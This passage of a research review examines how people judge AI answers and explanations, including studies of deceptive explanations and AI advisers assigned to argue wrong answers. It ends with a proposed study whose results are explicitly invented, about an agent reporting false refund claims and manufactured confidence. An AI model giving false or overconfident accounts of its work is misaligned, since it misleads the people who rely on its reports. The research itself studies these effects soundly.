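| | AI's answer correct | AI's answer wrong | Truth advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare hint | 25% | 32% | −7 points |
| Conversation | 81% | 48% | 33 points |

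Discussion may therefore help people recognise a sound argument. The evidence is weaker than the table suggests, because each adviser in this experiment was either always right or always wrong on these questions. In the first conversation, the gap was only six percentage points (65% to 59%). It grew over the next three, possibly because people were learning about the adviser.

In Experiment 4, the adviser was either GPT-5 or another participant. People ended up with the answer the AI argued for in 83% of conversations and the answer the human argued for in 65%. These totals include conversations in which the person and the adviser agreed from the start. When they disagreed in the first conversation, people ended up with the AI's answer 83% of the time and the human adviser's answer 50% of the time.

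The human advisers were not experts. The researchers also assigned them a side, and in about half of the conversations they had to argue against their own first answer. Their messages were about a quarter as long as the AI's. When they argued for a correct answer, they made at least one false statement in 35% of conversations, compared with 5% for the AI.

But people judged the human advisers' arguments at least as well. On the fifth question, they followed the AI 78% of the time when it was right and 63% when it was wrong. They followed the human 65% of the time when the human was right and 33% when the human was wrong. In signal-detection terms, their ability to tell right answers from wrong ones (d′) was about 0.4 with the AI and 0.8 with the human, and they were much more willing to accept the AI's arguments (c was about −0.55 for the AI and 0.03 for the human).

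Each adviser was right about half the time on this question, so these rates imply that people finished with the correct answer about 58% of the time after talking to the AI and 66% after talking to another person. Both this difference and the difference between the two truth advantages could be due to chance, but being more persuasive did not make the AI a more useful adviser here.

### Arguments for correct and wrong answers

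Conversations differ between participants, so it is hard to tell which part of a conversation persuades people. Palod and colleagues instead showed fixed text with each of the AI's exam answers, half of which were correct. Participants earned 25 cents for each answer they judged correctly. One of the five groups saw the *reasoning trace*, the long working text that some models write before they answer, and another saw a summary of it.

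| What participants saw | Judged correct | Share of those that were wrong | Truth advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer alone | 57.3% | 47.3% | 6 points |
| Summary of the reasoning | 58.5% | 43.6% | 15 points |
| Full reasoning trace | 64.5% | 41.9% | 21 points |
| Arguments for the answer | 66.0% | 43.9% | 16 points |
| Arguments for and against it | 57.3% | 40.9% | 21 points |

In Palod and colleagues' study, false trust, the share of accepted answers that are wrong, was highest among people who saw no explanation. Yet the paper concludes that reasoning traces and supporting arguments increase false trust. Both kinds of text led people to accept more answers overall. People also accepted slightly more of the wrong answers with supporting arguments, but not with full traces.

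The researchers also conclude that only the two-sided arguments helped people tell correct answers from wrong ones. But people who read the full trace had the same truth advantage as those who read the two-sided arguments and made the same share of correct judgements, 60.4%, though they were more likely to accept an answer. Each truth advantage has a margin of error of about 13 points, so even the difference between 6 and 21 points could be due to chance.

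The contrast is sharper when the answers with reasoning traces are split by whether participants found the trace helpful for understanding how the AI reached its answer. The published figures imply that when people found the trace helpful, they accepted 89% of correct answers and 84% of wrong ones, a truth advantage of only 5 points. When they found it unhelpful, they accepted 53% of correct answers and 22% of wrong ones, an advantage of 30 points. Participants rated the trace after judging the answer, so some may have called it helpful because they had already accepted its conclusion. Either way, a developer who chose the explanations users found most helpful could end up with ones that hide errors.

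### Explanations meant to mislead

Fan, Zhang and Yuan (2026), in *When AI Persuades*, asked 205 people to rate their trust in an AI's answers from 1 to 7. Each person saw 10 correct answers and 30 wrong ones, all with explanations, and the explanations for the wrong answers were meant to keep people's trust. Participants also chose the main reason for each rating. They chose the explanation about 65% of the time, and those ratings averaged 4.59 for correct answers and 4.53 for wrong ones. When they chose their own knowledge, the averages were 5.76 and 4.47.

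Fan and colleagues infer that people who rely on an explanation can't detect an error behind it. But sorting the ratings by the reason participants gave exaggerates the problem. A participant who spots a mistake will probably cite their own knowledge, which removes that rating from the explanation group and leaves the cases in which nobody noticed a mistake. Across all ratings, people at every level of education trusted the wrong answers less, by roughly 0.2 to 0.6 points.

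Question difficulty made a larger difference. On easy questions, trust averaged 4.98 for correct answers and 3.69 for wrong ones. On hard questions, people trusted the wrong answers slightly more than the correct ones. Like the results for unsure participants in the conversation experiments, this suggests that correct answers have an advantage only when readers know something about the subject. The study measured trust, not acceptance, so it can't show how many wrong answers people would have acted on.

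*Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI* (2024) reports a larger experiment, with 1,192 participants and 23,840 judgements. An AI classified information as true or false, sometimes deceptively, with or without an explanation. Deceptive classifications changed people's beliefs more when they came with an explanation. Deceptive explanations were also more persuasive than honest ones.

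Such a difference can arise even if deceptive text is not inherently more persuasive. If someone thinks a true claim is 80% likely to be true, an honest explanation can raise their belief by at most 20 percentage points, while a deceptive one can lower it by up to 80. Comparisons of how far beliefs moved should therefore account for people's initial beliefs.

### Giving up "I don't know"

In most of these experiments, participants had to pick an answer, so a researcher can't tell someone who believed the AI from someone who had no better idea. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) let participants decline to answer. In five experiments with 3,132 participants, the researchers asked six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform. They chose details that the AI they used nearly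 always got wrong.

In the first two experiments, people without an AI declined to answer 36% and 44% of the questions. When they could ask an AI, they declined 6% and 3%. The other three experiments added stakes for some participants, who gained 10 cents for a correct answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and got nothing for declining.

| Experiment | Stakes | Declined, no AI | Declined, with AI | Correct, no AI | Correct, with AI |
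|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | No | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
| 2 | Yes | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
| 3 | No | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| 3 | Yes | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
| 4 | No | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
| 4 | Yes | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

In Experiment 4 the AI's answer appeared automatically, and the effect was about as large as when people had to ask for it.

The results with stakes are more informative, because without stakes a wrong answer costs nothing and there is no reason to decline. Going by the averages for Experiment 3, someone without the AI would lose about 3 cents over the six questions, and someone with it about 36 cents. Stakes did make people more careful. They asked the AI less often (4.5 times instead of 5.3), declined more often and gave more correct answers.

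Marcoccia and colleagues suggest that a fluent answer lowers the threshold at which people decide they know enough to respond. The participants' confidence ratings fit a simpler explanation, that people kept the same threshold but mistakenly thought the AI was probably correct. In Experiment 2, participants with stakes were on average 38% confident in their answers without the AI and 74% confident with it. Since the gain and the loss were equal, the best threshold was 50%, so people who were more confident than that were right, by their own estimate, to respond.

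Whether it was sensible to defer to the AI depends on what participants could have known, and they had no feedback. So the fact that the advice was usually wrong doesn't prove the researchers' claim that deferring can't have been sensible. When the researchers put the same questions to several leading models, all of them failed on the hardest question but often got the others right. Someone used to models like those had good reason to expect a correct answer. If the AI had usually been right, participants would have scored higher by taking its answer instead of saying "I don't know", and no one has tested whether they would do so as readily in that case.

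### How assigned errors differ from ordinary ones

An AI that argues for a wrong answer because a researcher told it to may be either more or less convincing than one that gets the answer wrong by itself. If it could have given the correct answer, it may be able to avoid the weak points in its case. But Jones and colleagues point out that the correct answer in their experiments was nearly always the one the AI would have given anyway. The truth advantage might therefore arise partly because the AI is more persuasive when it argues for the answer it would normally give, in which case its unprompted errors would be more persuasive than its assigned ones.

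Their human advisers provide some evidence for this. On the fifth question, people who argued for a wrong answer succeeded 43% of the time if it had been their own first answer and 26% of the time if it hadn't. Each percentage comes from only about 30 conversations, and people may find it harder than an AI does to argue for something they think is false.

Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026), in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, used errors that the AI made on its own. GPT-4o predicted whether students would pass a class or whether people earned more than a certain income, and was right about 70% of the time. The 320 participants saw its prediction alone or with an explanation in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style. They each made 20 decisions and received feedback after every one.

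Explanations led people to follow the AI more often, but only the neutral ones produced a statistically significant increase. The effect was weaker with the extremely persuasive explanations, which also took people the longest to respond to. None of the styles detectably changed accuracy.

When the AI is right 70% of the time, more acceptance with no gain in accuracy is a bad sign. If explanations had made people accept an extra 5% of the correct predictions and an extra 5% of the wrong ones, accuracy would have risen by 2 percentage points. For accuracy to stay level, acceptance of wrong predictions must rise more than twice as much as acceptance of correct ones. An exploratory analysis by Marusich and colleagues also suggests a problem, since much of the extra acceptance was of wrong predictions. But a 2-point change in accuracy would be hard to detect in a study of this size, so the truth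 advantage may not have fallen at all.

The AI accuracy that researchers choose can also affect how people respond to the same explanation. As with the imperfect check described earlier, a warning sign that justifies rejecting an answer when the AI is often wrong may not justify it when the AI is nearly always right. An explanation that prevents errors when the AI is right 50% of the time might therefore change few decisions about a highly accurate AI.

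People may also read less carefully outside such experiments. Jones and colleagues required participants to exchange messages with the adviser before answering, and Palod and colleagues paid for correct judgements. Spillner and colleagues, who fixed their AI's accuracy at 73%, hid an instruction in one of its explanations to check whether participants were reading, and 87% of those shown that explanation missed the instruction. The explanation came with the easiest case, where the AI agreed with what participants had already chosen, so they had little reason to read on. They may read more closely when the AI contradicts them.

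Most of the people in the conversation experiments were psychology students at one American university, who earned nothing for being right and had no stake in questions such as whether the Earth is smoother than a billiard ball. Professionals may do better in their own field. In the dermatology study described earlier, the rates at which physicians switched to the AI's answer give a truth advantage of about 29 points, compared with 10 in the pooled conversations. But the researchers did not choose which cases the AI got wrong, so its mistakes may have fallen on cases that the physicians also found hard.

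## A worked study design for verdicts with graded confidence

The study proposed here would vary an AI's stated confidence and its state-change claims independently, which none of the experiments described so far did. Nobody has run the study, and all of its results are invented.

### The verdicts and the answer key

An AI agent returns clothes to an online shop that the researchers built for testing. For each job, the agent has to register the return and direct the refund to the customer's card. Every run ends with the verdict "The return is complete."

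The researchers run the agent many times and discard the runs in which it failed to register the return. They then draw 60 of the remaining runs at random. The refund went to the card in 42 of these, so accuracy is 70%. In the other 18, the agent chose store credit.

Discarding the complete failures lets the researchers attach the same true statement about the return to both correct and wrong verdicts, but it limits the results to jobs the agent at least half finished.

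For the answer key, a program reads the shop's database, and two people who haven't seen the agent's report check where each refund went. A third person settles any disagreement. With only 18 wrong verdicts, even two bad labels would noticeably distort f. Steyvers and colleagues also used human grades for their 336 trivia answers, although their automatic grader agreed with the human graders on 97% of them.

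### Four groups of readers

The researchers randomly divide 1,200 people into four groups of 300. Each person judges 20 verdicts, 14 correct and 6 wrong. Everyone can open a saved copy of the order page, which shows the item's status and any messages from the shop. The refund method is one click further, under "Return details". The software records both clicks.

- The *verdict-only group* sees "The return is complete" and nothing else.
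- The *own-wording group* also sees the agent's own justification. It begins with the agent's choice of "I am not sure", "I am fairly sure" or "I am absolutely sure" that the return is complete.
- The *random-confidence group* sees one of the same three sentences, picked at random, followed by a sentence that repeats the customer's request.
- The *claims group* also sees random confidence sentences, but in three-quarters of the reports a state-change claim replaces the repeated request.

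For a jacket, the second sentence would be one of these:

| State-change claim | Second sentence |
|---|---|
| Absent | You asked me to return the jacket and send the refund to your card. |
| True and relevant | After I submitted the form, the jacket's status changed from "Delivered" to "Return requested". |
| True but irrelevant | After I submitted the form, the jacket moved to the top of "Recently viewed". |
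| False | After I submitted the form, a message appeared saying "Refund sent to your card". |

Each of these sentences has 14 words and each confidence sentence has nine, because people tend to find longer explanations more convincing. The researchers ask the agent to keep its own justifications to about the same length.

The claim about the jacket's status is true in all 60 runs, so it doesn't help anyone tell correct verdicts from wrong ones. The message in the last row never appeared, because the test shop doesn't send one. Opening the order page shows that claim is false, but finding out where the refund went takes the second click.

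Comparing the irrelevant claim with no claim shows whether mentioning any change makes a report more convincing. Comparing the relevant claim with the irrelevant one shows how much the claim's content matters. For the false claim, the recorded clicks show whether people open the page less often when the agent says it is absolutely sure.

The reports without a claim are identical in the random-confidence and claims groups. If the two groups accept these reports at different rates, seeing claims in other reports has changed how people read, perhaps by making a missing claim look suspicious.

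No participant sees the same run twice, and the software shows each run about equally often in each version. Everyone signs the same consent form, which says the study involves some deception. Jones and colleagues told their participants this in advance and promised to explain it afterwards. In this study, the researchers should explain afterwards which verdicts were wrong, which claims were false, and that the software chose the confidence sentences.

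A small trial is worthwhile, because people may ignore either the report or the page. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) tested an AI fact-checker that came with two evidence documents per claim. In early sessions, people often read the documents and paid little attention to the AI. The researchers then asked people whether to use the AI's prediction, instead of whether the claim was true, and limited them to five minutes per claim.

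### Decisions, probabilities and pay

Participants choose "accept", "reject" or "cannot tell". In the study by Warren and colleagues, the only alternative to using the AI's prediction was "do more research", so the study needed a follow-up question to distinguish people who thought the AI was wrong from people who wanted more information. A "cannot tell" button records this difference directly. It also lets people admit ignorance, which they do less often after seeing an AI's answer.

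A right decision earns £1. Accepting a wrong verdict costs £3, rejecting a correct one costs £1, and "cannot tell" pays nothing. Someone who thinks a verdict has probability p of being correct expects to earn p − 3(1 − p) = 4p − 3 pounds by accepting it, which is positive when p is above 75%. Rejecting it has an expected payoff of 1 − 2p pounds, which is positive when p is below 50%. Between those values, "cannot tell" is best. A person who knows only that 70% of the verdicts are correct should therefore choose "cannot tell" or open the page.

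Participants then state the probability that the verdict is correct. The researchers pay them using a *proper scoring rule*, under which people do best by reporting what they believe. *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility* (Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson, 2022) describes one such rule. Under this rule, a person who reports probability q wins a prize with probability 1 − (1 − q)² if the verdict is correct and 1 − q² if it is wrong.

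Suppose someone believes that a verdict is 80% likely to be correct.

| Reported probability | Chance of winning if the verdict is correct | Chance of winning if it is wrong | Overall chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 91% | 51% | 0.8 × 91% + 0.2 × 51% = 83% |
| 80% | 96% | 36% | 0.8 × 96% + 0.2 × 36% = 84% |
| 100% | 100% | 0% | 0.8 × 100% + 0.2 × 0% = 80% |

Honest reporting gives the best chance of winning, but only by a small margin. Any misreport lowers that chance by the square of the error, so being 10 percentage points off lowers it by one percentage point.

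People may also misjudge the trade-off. Reporting 70% instead of 80% loses 5 points in the likely case and gains 15 in the unlikely one, which can look worthwhile. Danz and colleagues asked people to report probabilities that the instructions had already given them. Participants misreported much more often when they could see the detailed chances of winning, usually towards 50%. Without those figures, their misreports had no consistent direction.

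In the proposed study, answers biased towards 50% would make people's beliefs about "not sure" and "absolutely sure" verdicts look more alike than they are. The instructions should therefore say only that an honest answer gives the best chance of winning.

Paying people for both a decision and a belief about it can also distort the decision. *Nondistortionary Belief Elicitation* (Pęski and Stewart, 2025) describes a person who answers a multiple-choice question and then earns money for correctly judging whether that answer was right. Someone unsure of the right answer might deliberately pick an obviously wrong one, so that they can be certain of judging it correctly.

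Asking about the agent's verdict avoids this, since the reader's decision can't change where the refund went. At the end, the software picks one verdict at random and pays the reader for either the decision or the probability. Paying for only one also stops readers from using one answer to insure against the other.

### What three levels of confidence would show

In the own-wording group, the agent was "not sure" about 30 verdicts, "fairly sure" about 10 and "absolutely sure" about 20. It was more often right when it sounded surer.

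| Stated confidence | Accuracy, own wording | Accepted, own wording | Excess, own wording | Accuracy, random wording | Accepted, random wording | Excess, random wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not sure | 60% | 70% | 10 points | 70% | 74% | 4 points |
| Fairly sure | 70% | 85% | 15 points | 70% | 83% | 13 points |
| Absolutely sure | 85% | 96% | 11 points | 70% | 93% | 23 points |
| All | 70% | 81% | 11 points | 70% | 83% | 13 points |

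With the agent's own wording, acceptance rises by 26 points from the lowest confidence level to the highest and accuracy rises by 25, so the excess barely changes. People seem to give the agent's confidence about the right weight.

Because the wording is random, "absolutely sure" verdicts are no more accurate than "not sure" ones. The persuasion effect is the difference in how often people accept them, which is 19 points higher for "absolutely sure" verdicts.

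The bottom row doesn't show this effect, because it averages the low acceptance of hesitant reports with the high acceptance of confident ones. The two groups then look almost the same, with excesses of 11 and 13 points. The own-wording figures don't show that if the developer made the agent say "I am absolutely sure" every time, acceptance would rise to about 93% and the excess to 23 points, at least until readers noticed the errors.

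Whether the extra acceptance does harm depends on which verdicts people accept. Suppose the random-confidence group's results break down like this:

| Stated confidence | Correct verdicts accepted (h) | Wrong verdicts accepted (f) |
|---|---|---|
| Not sure | 80% | 60% |
| Fairly sure | 89% | 69% |
| Absolutely sure | 96% | 86% |

Per 100 verdicts, the strongest wording leads participants to accept 11.2 more correct verdicts and 7.8 more wrong ones. Only 59% of these extra acceptances are right, below the 75% needed for accepting to pay. Participants lose £12.20 compared with choosing "cannot tell" for those 19 verdicts.

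As suggested earlier, the researchers could tell half of the random-confidence group that the software chose the wording, to see whether the effect survives.

### The regression

A regression can estimate the effects of confidence and state-change claims together. Let P be the probability that a particular person accepts a particular verdict. "Reject" and "cannot tell" both count as not accepting. The model is

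z(P) = β₀ + β₁·correct + β₂·confidence + β₃·claim + β₄·(correct × confidence) + β₅·(correct × claim) + β₆·(confidence × claim) + β₇·(correct × confidence × claim) + person + verdict

where z is the function used earlier to calculate d′. The variable "correct" is +½ for a correct verdict and −½ for a wrong one. Each confidence level gets its own coefficient, measured against "not sure", and each type of claim gets one measured against no claim.

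*A Tutorial for Deception Detection Analysis* (Zloteanu and Vuorre, 2024) uses this kind of model for experiments in which people judge whether a speaker is lying. With this coding, the intercept β₀ equals −c, the readiness to accept, and β₁ equals d′. For "not sure" reports, z(80%) is 0.84 and z(60%) is 0.25, so β₀ is their average, 0.55, and β₁ is their difference, 0.59. For "absolutely sure" reports, β₀ is 1.42 and β₁ is 0.67.

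| Coefficient | Value | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| β₂ for "absolutely sure" | 1.42 − 0.55 = 0.87 | Persuasion: how much the wording raises acceptance of correct and wrong verdicts alike |
| β₄ for "absolutely sure" | 0.67 − 0.59 = 0.08 | Change in how well people tell correct verdicts from wrong ones |

The coefficients β₃ and β₅ do the same for state-change claims. A positive β₆ for the false claim with "absolutely sure" would mean that their combined effect on persuasion is larger than the sum of their separate effects.

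These interpretations hold only where the software assigned the wording. In the own-wording group, the reports in which the agent sounded sure describe different runs from those in which it sounded less sure, so β₂ would mix the effect of the wording with differences between the runs.

The last two terms are *random effects*. The person term accounts for some people accepting more verdicts than others, and the verdict term accounts for some verdicts being more believable. The full model should also let the effect of confidence vary between people and between verdicts. Its coefficients describe a typical person judging a typical verdict, so they tend to be somewhat larger than values calculated from group averages.

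Zloteanu and Vuorre explain that the model also avoids infinite values of d′ because it uses the other participants' results to estimate each person's ability.

Leaving out the verdict term can make a result look far more certain than it is. In the fact-checking study by Warren and colleagues, the 208 participants used 63% of the AI's predictions when its stated certainty was high and 47% when it was low. But the study had only eight claims, four at each level of certainty. If claims vary in believability with a standard deviation of 15 points, the difference between the averages of two sets of four has a standard error of about 11 points, so the 16-point gap could come from the choice of claims. The published test gives p < 0.001 because it treats the eight claims as fixed and allows only for differences between participants.

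Park and colleagues, by contrast, used 400 scenarios and showed each person only one, so earlier cases couldn't influence later judgements. In their statistical model, the drop in reported errors under confident wording has a p-value below 0.05, which is stronger evidence than the raw percentages suggest. But with one judgement per person, researchers can't tell whether someone accepted a verdict because they are generally trusting or because the text was convincing. Showing each person 20 verdicts makes that possible, and researchers can use each person's first judgement to check whether earlier cases influenced later ones.

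### How the number of verdicts limits precision

Recruiting more people can't make up for having few verdicts, because excess acceptance is an average of scores, one for each verdict. A verdict's score is the share of people who accept it, minus 1 if the verdict is correct. If the verdict is wrong, nothing is subtracted.

With an unlimited number of people, the researchers would know each verdict's acceptance rate exactly. Suppose that rate is h = 0.95 for every correct verdict and f = 0.80 for every wrong one, the rates from the report's first example. A correct verdict then scores 0.95 − 1 = −0.05 and a wrong one scores 0.80 − 0 = 0.80, a difference of 0.85.

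The average still depends on how many correct and wrong verdicts happened to be in the sample. A quantity that takes one of two values, the first with probability a, has a standard deviation equal to the gap between the values multiplied by √(a(1 − a)). Here that is 0.85 × √0.21 = 0.39. Dividing by the square root of the number of verdicts, n, gives the standard error:

**SE(E) = (1 − h + f)·√(a(1 − a)/n)**

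With 60 verdicts, the standard error is 0.39/√60 = 0.05, or 5 points, so the study would measure an excess of 20.5 points with a margin of error of about 10 points either way. The number of people does not appear in the formula. Halving the standard error would take 240 verdicts.

An easier solution is to measure accuracy on a larger sample that participants never see. Suppose a program grades 2,000 runs from the same population, and people check its grades on 100 correct and 100 wrong runs. If the program grades about 95% of each kind correctly, the standard error of accuracy is about 2.2 points by Lee and colleagues' formula. Combining this accuracy estimate with the measured h and f reduces the standard error of E to a little over 2 points, even if verdicts of the same kind vary somewhat in how believable they are.

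Lee and colleagues also suggest checking about ten runs of each kind first, then using the results to decide how to divide the remaining checks. If most runs are correct and the program is about equally reliable on both kinds, more of the remaining checks should usually go to the correct runs.

Measuring the persuasion effect takes far fewer verdicts than measuring E. Every verdict in the random-confidence group appears with all three wordings, so chance differences in accuracy cancel out. If the effect varies between verdicts with a standard deviation of 15 points, sampling 60 verdicts contributes a standard error of 15/√60, or about 2 points, so a 19-point effect would be easy to detect.

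Showing that discrimination stayed the same is much harder. Even with 300 people in the group, the margin of error on the 0.08 change in d′ is at least 0.2. Zloteanu and Vuorre recommend deciding in advance which differences are too small to matter, and use ±0.1 as an example. The proposed study could not rule out a change larger than 0.1.

Their example shows how wide such margins can be. It uses artificial data modelled on a real experiment, with 106 people judging 40 videos each. Despite 4,240 judgements, the 95% interval for d′ ran from −0.35 to 0.38.

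The researchers should simulate many sets of results for the whole design, including differences between people, and count how often the analysis finds the effect. Jones and colleagues used simulations based on pilot data to choose the size of their first experiment.

### What could distort the results

*What participants know about accuracy.* People who expect the agent to be right 90% of the time can sensibly accept nearly every verdict. To measure how much this expectation matters, the researchers tell half of each group that about 70% of the verdicts are correct. If the informed people accept far fewer verdicts, the excess in the other half came mainly from high expectations. An informed person may still accept an "absolutely sure" verdict because they think confident verdicts are correct more than 70% of the time, and the probability they state will show whether they think so.

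The main part of the study should not tell participants the right answer after each verdict. Customers often get no such feedback, and it would soon give people in the random-confidence group reason to ignore the wording. After 20 verdicts, they would have seen about seven at each level of confidence, with about five correct at each. A second block of 20 new verdicts, with feedback, could show how quickly the persuasion effect fades.

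Studies usually include more AI errors than real use would, because an agent that is right 95% of the time would make only about three errors in 60 runs. The added errors can turn a negative excess into a positive one. Warren and colleagues made half of their AI's predictions wrong, and people used 73% of the correct ones and 36% of the wrong ones, so the share they used was about 5 points higher than the share that was correct. At the same two rates, with an AI that was right 95% of the time, the share used would be 23 points lower than the share that was correct.

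The harm from persuasion also depends on the agent's accuracy. If the agent in the proposed study were 95% accurate and h and f stayed the same, the strongest wording would lead participants to accept 15.2 more correct verdicts and 1.3 more wrong ones per 100 verdicts. About 92% of the extra acceptances would be right, so participants would gain £11.30 instead of losing £12.20.

This calculation assumes that people judge each verdict the same way when errors are rare. To test that, another 300 people could each judge 19 correct verdicts and one wrong one. This would give 300 judgements of wrong verdicts, enough to detect a change in f of about 10 points.

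*Expertise.* Someone who handles returns for a living may go straight to "Return details". A short test would measure this expertise better than self-rated knowledge, which is a poor guide. Zhu and colleagues, for example, admitted only students who had passed a test of mathematics and English to their study of mathematical answers. Here, participants could inspect a few order pages without the agent's report and say whether each return was complete. Adding their scores to the regression would show whether skilled people resist confident wording or only catch more errors when they check.

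### What a report should publish

- How the researchers chose the verdicts, how many were correct and wrong, and how accurate the AI is in ordinary use.
- How they made the answer key, how often the people checking it disagreed, and any correction for mistakes in it.
- Every text that participants saw, its length, and whether the AI, the researchers or chance determined the wording.
- What participants knew about the AI's accuracy, the payments, the deception and the results of their decisions.
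- The numbers of "accept", "reject" and "cannot tell" responses to correct and wrong verdicts, separately for each group, confidence level and type of claim.
- A, a, E, h and f, with margins of error that allow for the choice of both people and verdicts.
- The persuasion effect on correct verdicts and on wrong ones, with the full regression and its random effects.
- The stated probabilities, with a measure of discrimination and a measure of calibration.
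- How often people opened the order page and the return details, for each version of the report.
- The number of people excluded, the reasons, and the main results with those people included.
- The analysis plan as it stood before data collection, and every departure from it.
- The analysis code and the anonymous data, with one row per judgement and labels for the person, the verdict and the wording.
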